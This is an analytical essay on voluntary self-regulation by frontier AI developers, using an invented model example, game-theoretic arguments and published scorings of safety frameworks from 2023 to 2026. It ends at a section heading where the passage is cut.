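# AI companies writing their own risk rules: feasibility, conflicts of interest and track record

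## What it means for AI companies to write their own rules

Self-regulation of artificial intelligence means that companies that build AI systems write the rules on the dangers of those systems and, for the most part, apply the rules to themselves. As of December 2026, it is also the American government's chosen way of handling those dangers. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have promised to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board-level review. These voluntary promises set dates for an accord the companies signed at the White House on 29 September (the September accord).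 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Governments have asked AI companies for texts of this kind since 2023, often giving them only weeks or months to write them. They ask because the companies know their models better than any ministry does and can change a rule in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years. But the company that drafts a rule also pays to follow it, and its competitors gain if their own rules are less strict. Whether the companies' knowledge and speed outweigh this conflict of interest is largely an empirical question. The AI industry's own record is barely three years long, so much of the evidence has to come from older industries that wrote their own rules.

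The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most have published a frontier safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, the level at which it acts, and what it then does.

### Four jobs and who does them

"Self-regulation" covers four separate jobs: drafting the rules, approving them or sending them back, checking whether the company complies, and punishing breaches. One company can do all four, but it doesn't have to, and a reason to give it one job is often not a reason to give it the next. For example, if developers understand their models best, that is a good reason to let them draft the rules, but not to let them decide their own fines.

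| Arrangement | Drafts the rule | Approves it | Checks compliance | Punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies | The companies | The company, or an auditor it hires | Nobody with legal power to do so |
| Co-regulation | The companies | A public authority, which can also reject or replace the draft | Varies | Usually the public authority |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each company, because the law requires it | The company, sometimes with a regulator's consent | The company, with the state able to investigate | The state |
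| Self-regulatory organisation | A body that the industry funds | The body, sometimes subject to a public regulator | The body's inspectors | The body, by fines or expulsion |

In self-regulation proper, companies write the rules and apply them to themselves, with no legal duty to do so. The September accord belongs in that row. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), meaning that no court will enforce it. The accord does bring in an external auditor, an outside party that checks whether a company follows its stated controls. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the auditor's task as verifying that the controls work as expected. This moves part of the third job outside the company, though the company still picks the auditor and writes the controls that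 the auditor checks.

Under co-regulation, companies draft the rules, and a public authority can approve the draft, reject it or replace it with its own. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this, although independent experts wrote it and the companies only commented. Under enforced self-regulation, the law requires each company to write its own rules and punishes it for breaking them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI follows that pattern.

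A self-regulatory organisation is a body, funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the industry. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties, so the term "self-regulatory" is slightly misleading. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the three companies' plan to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body on FINRA's model. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is still undecided what the AI body could do to a member that broke its rules.

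Any arrangement in the table may also have a government backstop, meaning that the state can credibly impose its own rules if the industry's are missing or too weak. A backstop does none of the four jobs day to day, but it matters because companies that expect a law if they fail will probably draft their rules differently from those that don't.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

A framework starts with a list of risk domains, the kinds of catastrophe the company commits to watch for. Most frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Many add AI that automates AI research, and some add models that evade human control. Frameworks usually leave out job losses and biased decisions, however much harm these cause.

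Within each domain, the company sets one or more capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. The thresholds are based on what a model could help somebody do, whether or not anybody has done it, so that the company can act before harm occurs.

Tests then measure a given model against the thresholds. They range from sets of exam questions, which are quick to run, to trials with human volunteers, which take weeks. A framework should state when the company runs them (only before release, or also during training) and how hard testers must try to draw out the model's best performance, because too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. Some developers therefore set an alarm score somewhat below the real threshold.

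There are two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computers could run. Deployment measures limit what customers can do with the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and restrictions on who may buy access. If the safeguards are not ready, the framework may call for a delay.

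The remaining two parts are procedural. One names the person or committee that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether it may go on sale. The other sets out who can change the framework, whose consent they need, and whether the public is told before or after the change.

In an invented framework, a model crosses the biology threshold if it at least doubles the share of people with basic training who can write a workable plan for producing a dangerous pathogen. The framework requires a trial with volunteers if a model scores 60% or more on a set of laboratory questions. An invented model, Heron, scores 68%, so the trial goes ahead. Twenty people work with Heron and the internet, and twenty with the internet alone. Graders judge seven plans workable in the first group (35%) and four in the second (20%). Heron has multiplied the success rate by 1.75, which is below the threshold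 of 2.

Heron has not crossed the threshold as literally written, but the figure of 1.75 is very rough because the groups are so small. If Heron made no difference, chance alone would give its group a lead at least that large about one time in four. The true multiple could also easily be 3. The framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, after advice from a safety committee. In this story, the chief executive cautiously treats the threshold as crossed.

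That triggers the safeguards. The company may sell Heron only with a filter that blocks dangerous biology content, and only if hired testers spend 100 hours trying to get around the filter and find no general method. They find one after 60 hours. Engineers rebuild the filter, a second team of testers fails to break it, the security staff confirm that the model's weights are well protected, and the chief executive approves the release. Heron goes on sale five weeks late.

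The chief executive could instead have noted that 1.75 is less than 2 and released Heron the day the trial ended. Or, if the amendment clause allowed changes with notice published afterwards, the chief executive could have waited for the testers' bad news and then raised the threshold from double to triple. Either course would have complied with the framework's wording. In a case like Heron's, the outcome depends at least as much on who interprets an ambiguous result and who can rewrite the framework as on its numbers, which attract most of the attention.

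### When a framework is credible

In what follows, a framework is "credible" if its text is specific enough to be broken, an outsider could notice a breach, and a breach has consequences for the company.

Many promises are so vague that they are hard to break. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to "investing in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", which a large technology company could hardly fail to do, since any spending would count. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 is easier to check, because on 1 January each company either has one or does not. The words "aim to" can also make a promise hard to break. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have an independent committee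 of its board meet" by the end of January, so a company whose committee never meets can still say that it aimed to.

Developers sometimes have good reason to be vague. The science of testing models is young, and an exact figure may turn out within months to measure the wrong thing. The Heron framework could have dealt with this by stating how to decide when results are unclear, for example by treating the threshold as crossed unless the trial rules out a doubling. Such a rule would allow for the uncertainty and still be definite enough to show whether the developer had broken it.

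An outsider's ability to notice a breach depends on what the company promised. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, or a test report alongside a new model, but outsiders would learn that seven plans succeeded against four, or that the first filter lasted 60 hours, only if the hypothetical developer told them. An external auditor can help outsiders detect breaches, but less so if the report goes only to the company that paid for it.

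A company that breaks its promise can face a fine, a lost contract, expulsion from an industry body, a lawsuit, the departure of staff who joined because of the promise, or embarrassment. The size of the penalty matters too. If each week of delay cost Heron's developer $10 million in sales, a $1 million fine would do little to make it wait five weeks.

A rule can be credible, in that the company can be expected to follow it, and still be too weak to protect anybody. A company could publish a precise threshold, open its test results to everybody and accept ruinous penalties for breaking its rule, yet set the threshold so high that a catastrophe would happen before it was reached. People who agree about whether a company will follow its rule often disagree about whether the rule is strong enough.

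### One company's rules and shared rules

Heron's developer could adopt its framework without asking anyone. A shared framework, one set of risk rules that several competing companies agree to follow, needs every company's consent, and a rule that barely affects one company can put another out of business. Suppose a rival publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. People who download the weights can remove any filter that came with them, whereas Heron's filter runs on its developer's own servers, where customers cannot alter it. A shared rule requiring filters that no user could remove would add little to what Heron's developer already spends, but it would in effect forbid the rival's way of releasing its models. The rival will object, not unreasonably, that the rule is a competitor's business plan presented as a safety measure.

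Rival companies that write rules together have to settle questions that a single company doesn't face: which models count as frontier models, which tests everyone runs, who sees the results, and what happens when a member leaves. They need common tests because a score of 68% on one company's private questions can't be compared with a score on another's. Not every large developer wants to discuss shared rules. Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a joint standards body.

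In return, a shared framework would reduce the competitive penalty for caution. While Heron was held back five weeks for its filter, customers could go elsewhere. If the competitor had to stop at the same threshold, Heron's developer would lose less business from the delay and have less reason to treat 1.75 as a pass. The September accord does not yet provide a shared framework. It calls for each company to have its own internal standards by deadlines in December, and six companies could meet those deadlines with quite different standards.

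### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
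- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- 3 February 2025: Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
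- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis proposes an American-led standards body, by the account of 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).
- 24 September 2026: The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will go ahead with such a body on their own.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the title given by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
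- 3 December 2026: The signatories and the administration's AI task force set the deadlines of 31 December and 31 January.

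## Theory: what companies know, what they want, and when their drafts can be trusted

Arguments for letting AI companies write their own rules usually rely on three premises: companies know their systems best, they can revise rules quickly, and they comply more readily with rules they wrote. Each premise is at least partly true, but even together they don't show that companies should decide the final text.

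### What companies know, and who needs the pen

An AI developer's staff know about unpublished tests and recent filter failures that outsiders rarely learn about. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes a similar gap at an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, for over a week each time. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

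However, a regulator can draw on a company's knowledge without letting the company write the rules. It can demand test results, question engineers, recruit from the industry, and publish a draft for companies to correct. Drug companies run the trials of their own medicines and know far more about them than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, yet the agency decides what evidence is good enough. Technical knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. The engineers behind Heron, the invented model, could estimate that it multiplied volunteers' success rate by 1.75, but they couldn't determine through engineering alone whether the limit should be a doubling.

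A defender of company drafting could reply that companies say little when a regulator asks. One American drug executive told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer only the questions inspectors put to them and to volunteer nothing, so a regulator has to know what to ask. Company drafting doesn't remove this obstacle, since a company that would hide a hazard from an inspector can also leave it out of its own rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also notes that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The remedy is independent expertise, but it takes years to build, and that delay is probably the best argument for letting companies draft in the meantime.

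Braithwaite argued that a rule for one company can change faster than a rule for a whole industry, because nobody has to work out how every other firm might exploit the new wording. When a new danger appears, willing companies can follow stricter rules while the regulator is still arguing with the unwilling ones. Speed matters a lot in AI, where a test can go out of date within months. But a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one, and the pressure to loosen will be greatest when a model ready for sale has just failed a test.

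Requiring a public authority's consent would slow revisions down, though maybe not by much. American mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most coal companies' safety plans in a couple of person-days, while an innovative plan could take up to thirty. If ten frontier developers each submitted a plan that took thirty, the reviews would take 300 person-days, well under two years of one official's time. AI frameworks are surely harder to judge than plans for supporting a mine roof, but even ten times the effort would occupy only about fourteen people for a year.

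Research on organisations, cited by Braithwaite, gives the premise about compliance some support. It found that people accept decisions more readily, and carry them out better, when they took part in making them. Braithwaite expected a weaker effect where an agency had vetoed the company's first draft. But companies also take part when they comment on a regulator's draft, so the research only partly supports letting companies write the rules. High compliance may also just mean that the rule was easy. An argument on the other side, which Braithwaite takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, is that managers often struggle to make staff follow a safety rule, such as wearing a helmet, until they can say that the government insists on it. A law might similarly help a safety team that wants to hold back a profitable model.

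### How a conflict of interest shows in a text

Perhaps the simplest way for a company to protect itself is to set the threshold where it already passes. Suppose Heron's developer had seen early trial results before it chose a doubling as its limit. The figure would look like a scientific judgement but would require nothing new of the company. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a former congressional staffer who thought that large companies may want regulation to codify their existing practices, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Readers can check whether the company had to change anything when the rule took effect. If it didn't, the rule may still be a good one, since the company may already have been careful, but it isn't evidence that the company will accept a rule that requires it to change.

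Leaving out a costly risk is harder to spot, because the reader has to notice an absence. Coglianese and Lazer observed in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that companies may see little benefit in listing hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, particularly if the hazards are expensive to fix. Companies may therefore keep quiet about the hazards for which their inside knowledge is most valuable. In a frontier safety framework, the likely sign is a gap in scope, such as rules that apply only once a model goes on sale and not during the months when the company's own engineers are using it.

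Companies keep discretion through phrases such as "where appropriate", and through clauses that let the chief executive decide or let the company amend the text without anyone else's consent. Braithwaite describes how vague wording hampered prosecutors in accounting cases. Most countries' laws required little more than "true and fair" accounts, so an accused company could easily find an eminent accountant to call its methods acceptable. An AI developer whose framework forbids "unacceptable" risks could probably also find an expert to call its risks acceptable.

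Some rules burden smaller rivals more than their author. A $5 million audit equals 0.05% of sales for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. Seeking such rules is the classic form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes public rules for its own benefit, and critics often suspect it when large AI companies ask for regulation. There is little evidence that it drives AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because interest groups could capture it, finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A rule against a rival's business model, such as a restriction on publishing model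 weights, seems a more realistic worry than one that is merely expensive.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to learn what experts feared from industry influence. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, to academics, and to people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose models, so the answers are informed suspicions about what companies want.

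Most interviewees feared that company influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. Asked how companies exert influence, they named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. One think-tank executive thought that texts such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. If so, a text that companies write for themselves matters even when it isn't binding, because legislators who start from it will probably end up fairly close to it.

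Almost three years ago, most of the interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. Some researchers are now far more alarmed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. It counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms, but much of that count has little to do with who drafts safety rules, because it includes the framing of public debate and disputes over copyright and labour law.

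### When a voluntary plan replaces a law

If weak regulation is the main danger, then forestalling, or adopting voluntary rules to make binding law less likely, deserves the most attention. A reader can't identify it from any single clause, but might suspect it if a company publishes a plan just as a bill is advancing and the plan covers the same issues with weaker requirements.

Suppose a proposed law would cost a company 100 and bring the public benefits worth 100, while a voluntary plan would cost the company 8 and bring the public benefits worth 30. If the company adopts the plan and the law passes anyway, the law supersedes the plan, so the public gets 100 in total and the company pays 100 on top of the 8 it spent on the plan.

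Suppose the law has a 60% chance of passing and the plan would cut that to 20%. Without the plan, the company expects to pay 60. With it, the company expects to pay 28 (8 for the plan plus a 20% chance of paying 100), a saving of 32. The public's expected benefit falls by 16, from 60 to 44, with 20 coming from the law and 24 from the 80% chance that the plan stays in place.

If the law had only a 30% chance to begin with and the plan again lowers it to 20%, the public's expected benefit rises from 30 to 44, and the company's expected cost falls from 30 to 28. As long as the plan leaves the law with a 20% chance, the company gains by volunteering if the original chance was above 28%, and the public gains if it was below 44%, so both gain between those figures. Above 44%, the company gains at the public's expense, and it gains more the likelier the law was. The same plan can therefore be good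 or bad for the public, depending on a probability that nobody can observe.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, consumers must pay to organise before they can get a law passed. Companies move first, and can restrain themselves just enough that organising is no longer worth the cost. Under the conditions the economists set out, both sides are then better off, because companies avoid a costlier law and consumers get some improvement without paying for a political fight.

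Adapting the invented example shows why. Suppose the law has a 60% chance if the public campaigns for it and no chance otherwise. With the plan in place, campaigning would bring the public 72 (60 from the law, plus a 40% chance of keeping the plan's 30), minus the cost of the campaign. Not campaigning would bring it 30. A well-informed public therefore gives up the campaign only if it costs more than 42. But at that cost, campaigning without the plan would have brought the public less than 18 (60 minus the cost), so it is better off with the plan's 30.

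This reasoning assumes that the people who would benefit from the law know what the company's plan is worth, that the company sticks to the plan after the campaign ends, and that those people decide whether to fight for the law. All three assumptions look doubtful for AI. Few voters can tell how much a frontier safety framework is worth, and a company that can amend its framework alone can weaken it once the bill has failed. Legislators may also drop the law without the public choosing to give it up, if they decide that the companies have solved the problem. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on environmental rules in which modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict regulation.

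The economists de Bettignies and Robinson also show how the optimistic result can fail. In their model, some companies lobby for bad rules and then profit from doing better than those rules require. Corporate responsibility can then raise or lower social welfare, depending on how costly it is to capture the political process. Even the evidence from Maxwell and colleagues suggests that voluntary restraint depends on a real threat of regulation. They found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when more people joined conservation groups, which they used as a measure of that threat.

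### Why rivals struggle to keep a shared rule

A shared framework adds another problem, because each company has to worry about what the others do. Suppose two developers agree to hold back any model that crosses a threshold until its safeguards are ready. If both keep the agreement, each earns 10 (the numbers are again invented). If one quietly releases early, it earns 13 and the other earns 6. If both release early, neither gets ahead and an accident becomes more likely, so each earns 8. Each developer earns more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both break it than when both keep it.

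A penalty can fix this if breaches are detected. A developer gains 3 by cheating on a partner that complies, so the expected penalty has to be more than 3. That requires a fine of more than 6 if the other side detects half of all breaches, and more than 30 if it detects only one in ten.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the same temptation in a race between three developers. Each divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. Moving faster improves a developer's odds of winning the market, while part of the extra risk of catastrophe falls on its rivals. In the model, the racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research. If only one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow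 part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

Gan's model also suggests that it matters what a shared rule covers. Making every developer devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on research lowers it to about 4%. These probabilities shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition to make the developers race at the assumed speed. The gap between the two policies is more informative, though it also depends on the scenario.

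Companies might still restrain themselves out of fear. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that care only about profit. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes more likely the further the leading model gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies race if the danger is low. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and a leader that gets too far ahead of safety knowledge will pause. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. A shared framework could probably help most in that middle range, since a public agreement may be enough to change expectations. But Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities internally, because a company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival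 responds.

AI companies share a reputation, which gives them another reason to cooperate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the industry, and compares this to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another. But each company is also tempted to free-ride, because it keeps all the money it saves on safety while its competitors suffer much of the damage when something goes wrong. The paper therefore predicts that developers left to themselves will take too little care, and argues that a mandate could even raise their profits.

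Customers could reward careful companies if they could recognise them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes self-regulation in data protection as a game with two stable outcomes. Companies all govern their data well if customers can compare them, and all do it badly if customers can't, because no company gains by investing in care that buyers can't see. Legal sanctions remove the bad outcome by making a breach cost more than compliance. Customers are even less able to help with catastrophic risks. A bank that buys access to a model can't inspect the security around its weights, and most victims of an engineered pandemic would not have been customers.

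The remaining option is outside inspection. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four scenarios for governing AI models while they are in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Its version of self-regulation has no independent certifier, and several of the technical checks it considers mean little unless a trusted third party vouches for them. An industry body with its own inspectors would do better in this respect.

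Braithwaite gives an example of a danger that such a body could have made visible. Two drug companies tested a competitor's product, MER/29, and found it dangerous. They had no industry body to tell, so they warned only the manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. A joint AI body could at least receive such warnings. It would also need a penalty that its members feared, but antitrust law limits what competitors may do to one another.

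### Company drafts with a regulator behind them

Braithwaite wanted to use companies' skill at drafting and inspecting without trusting their motives. He thought companies were often better able than the government to police their own conduct, but not necessarily more willing. In his version of enforced self-regulation, an agency invites public comment on the rules each company writes, then approves them or sends them back. The agency may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature. A company that writes no rules could face a heavier penalty than one that breaks its rules, since companies might otherwise find it safest to write nothing.

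The company also pays for an internal compliance group, and government inspectors spend most of their time checking that this group is independent and tough. If management overrules the group, the group's director must tell the agency or face prosecution. If Heron's developer had worked under such a law, the chief executive could still have released the model on the day the trial ended. But if the compliance director had ordered a delay, the agency would have heard that the chief executive overruled it.

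Braithwaite admitted that companies would write their rules to evade the spirit of the law. Their lawyers would spend longer on the text than any official could, and some clauses would get past the agency. He could reply only that companies find loopholes in government rules too, and that simple rules for a single company may contain fewer. He also thought some limits were too important to negotiate company by company. For example, the maximum level of coal dust should be the same in every mine, and a mine that cannot meet it should close. A threshold for help with biological weapons looks like such a limit, because one lax developer would endanger everybody.

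Coglianese and Lazer asked when governments should use what they call management-based regulation, which requires companies to plan for a public goal but lets them choose the methods. A government can instead prescribe a technology, which works when companies are alike and change slowly, or a result, which works when officials can measure it. Requiring plans makes most sense when companies differ and results are hard to measure. Frontier AI seems to fit, since methods change within months and nobody can wait for catastrophes to find out whose safeguards work.

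The company's incentives then determine what the government has to enforce. Sometimes a company wouldn't study a problem unprompted but would profit from acting on what it learned, so the government only has to require the study. Massachusetts relied on this when it required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer thought that companies more often have too little reason either to plan or to act, so the government must enforce both.

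Enforcing only the action can backfire, as one of their examples shows. A company sees a 10% chance that a study will uncover a saving of $1 million, so it would pay up to $100,000 for the study. Then it learns that the study also has a 10% chance of uncovering a danger that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix. The study is now worth minus $100,000, so the company would rather not do it. A developer whose framework requires a delay after every bad test result has a similar reason to test less thoroughly, so a regulator would have to enforce the testing as well as the delay.

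For this to work, officials must be able to judge plans, check whether companies follow them, and impose penalties large enough to matter. American food regulators found that difficult. Three years after the FDA began requiring fish processors to write safety plans, most of the plans still didn't comply with its rule, and the agency could inspect each processor only about once a year. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could assess only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

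Outside auditors can make a regulator's resources go further. However, Coglianese and Lazer warned that auditors have reason to please the companies that pay them, so the regulator has to check the auditor as well as the company. A regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps ten companies to watch instead of thousands, but it would still need staff who can tell a good test for dangerous capabilities from a bad one. Many people with that skill work for the developers.

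## Studies of the texts: what companies have written

If the theory is right, the rules companies write should set thresholds the companies already meet, have gaps where a risk is expensive to control, and leave them plenty of discretion. Enough companies have now published frameworks for researchers to check this.

### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The pledge was unusually easy to check because it called for a public document by a known date.

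Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. By September 2024 only four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and another 13 had promised one but not yet published it. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft and Amazon followed within days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft by the deadline and released its final version in August.

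By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the research group that first proposed such frameworks in 2023, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The pledge included no penalty for companies that didn't comply.

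Each leading American developer evidently managed to write its own framework, or at least a draft, in the nine months allowed by the Seoul pledge. The September accord allows about four months for minimum internal standards, which looks feasible for companies that can start from an existing text. But the Seoul pledge let each company set its own thresholds, so companies could meet its deadline without reaching agreement with their rivals.

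### Counting clauses and grading them

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the contents of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models on sale, some form of accountability, and a way to update the text. Only nine set capability thresholds, which are supposed to trigger everything else in a framework; those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

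METR's count gives weak and strong clauses equal weight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how much each company had promised. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

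Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These totals are low, but they were measured against what industries with decades of practice do, a standard the researchers meant as an aspiration. The individual findings are more informative. No company promised that outside evaluators could publish their findings without interference, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a filter. Most thresholds relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. Companies can set numerical thresholds, as OpenAI did for AI that improves itself. Its highest threshold includes a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

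Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. This is encouraging for a shared framework, because rivals could combine existing clauses into a much stronger text than any of them has now. The score would be 75% for governance alone, probably because companies can borrow from the way banks and airlines already use risk committees and auditors. It would be only 39% for analysing risks, where the methods may not exist yet.

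However, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep its promises. G42 of the United Arab Emirates came third with 24%, and SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The researchers disclosed this, but it shows that conflicts of interest are not limited to companies.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each reviewer decided how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Readers can compare the framework grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety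 Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with the SaferAI scores.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The two organisations disagree about Google DeepMind. The institute rated it level with Anthropic in December 2025, while SaferAI rated it just below Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit promises in the frameworks, and that Google DeepMind's text relies heavily on words like "may".

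Anthropic's rise to a B- is odder, because in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready, and the reviewers told it to reverse that decision. They may have given it credit for the regular risk reports and provisions for outside review that the new text added. Outsiders can't tell, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and a change of a third of a grade is weak evidence in any case.

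Mistral, which came last in July with an F, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. The company argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe would also be a risk. Mistral has a point about filters, which work differently when anyone can download the model. But a developer can still test a model before publishing it and write down what result would stop the release, as Mistral promised in Seoul to do. Axios noted that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of caution, so their F isn't a neutral verdict. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey.

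A score based on a policy's text mostly measures whether the text is specific enough to be broken. It can't show whether the company follows the policy, and it can underrate a company that does more than it publishes. It is also little evidence of whether a rule is strict enough. Heron's developer set an exact threshold, a doubling, and would have outscored most real companies on numerical thresholds even if it had picked that number because its model already passed. Scoring may also reward rash promises, because a company that promises to pause scores higher, until it drops the promise, than one that admitted from the start that it might not pause.

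Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends its looser wording. The company removed some testing details because new research can make specific methods obsolete, and it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. This is a reasonable objection to fixing a test years ahead, but a weaker one to stating how much risk the company will accept, since it can keep that limit while changing the test.

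### Four thresholds for one danger

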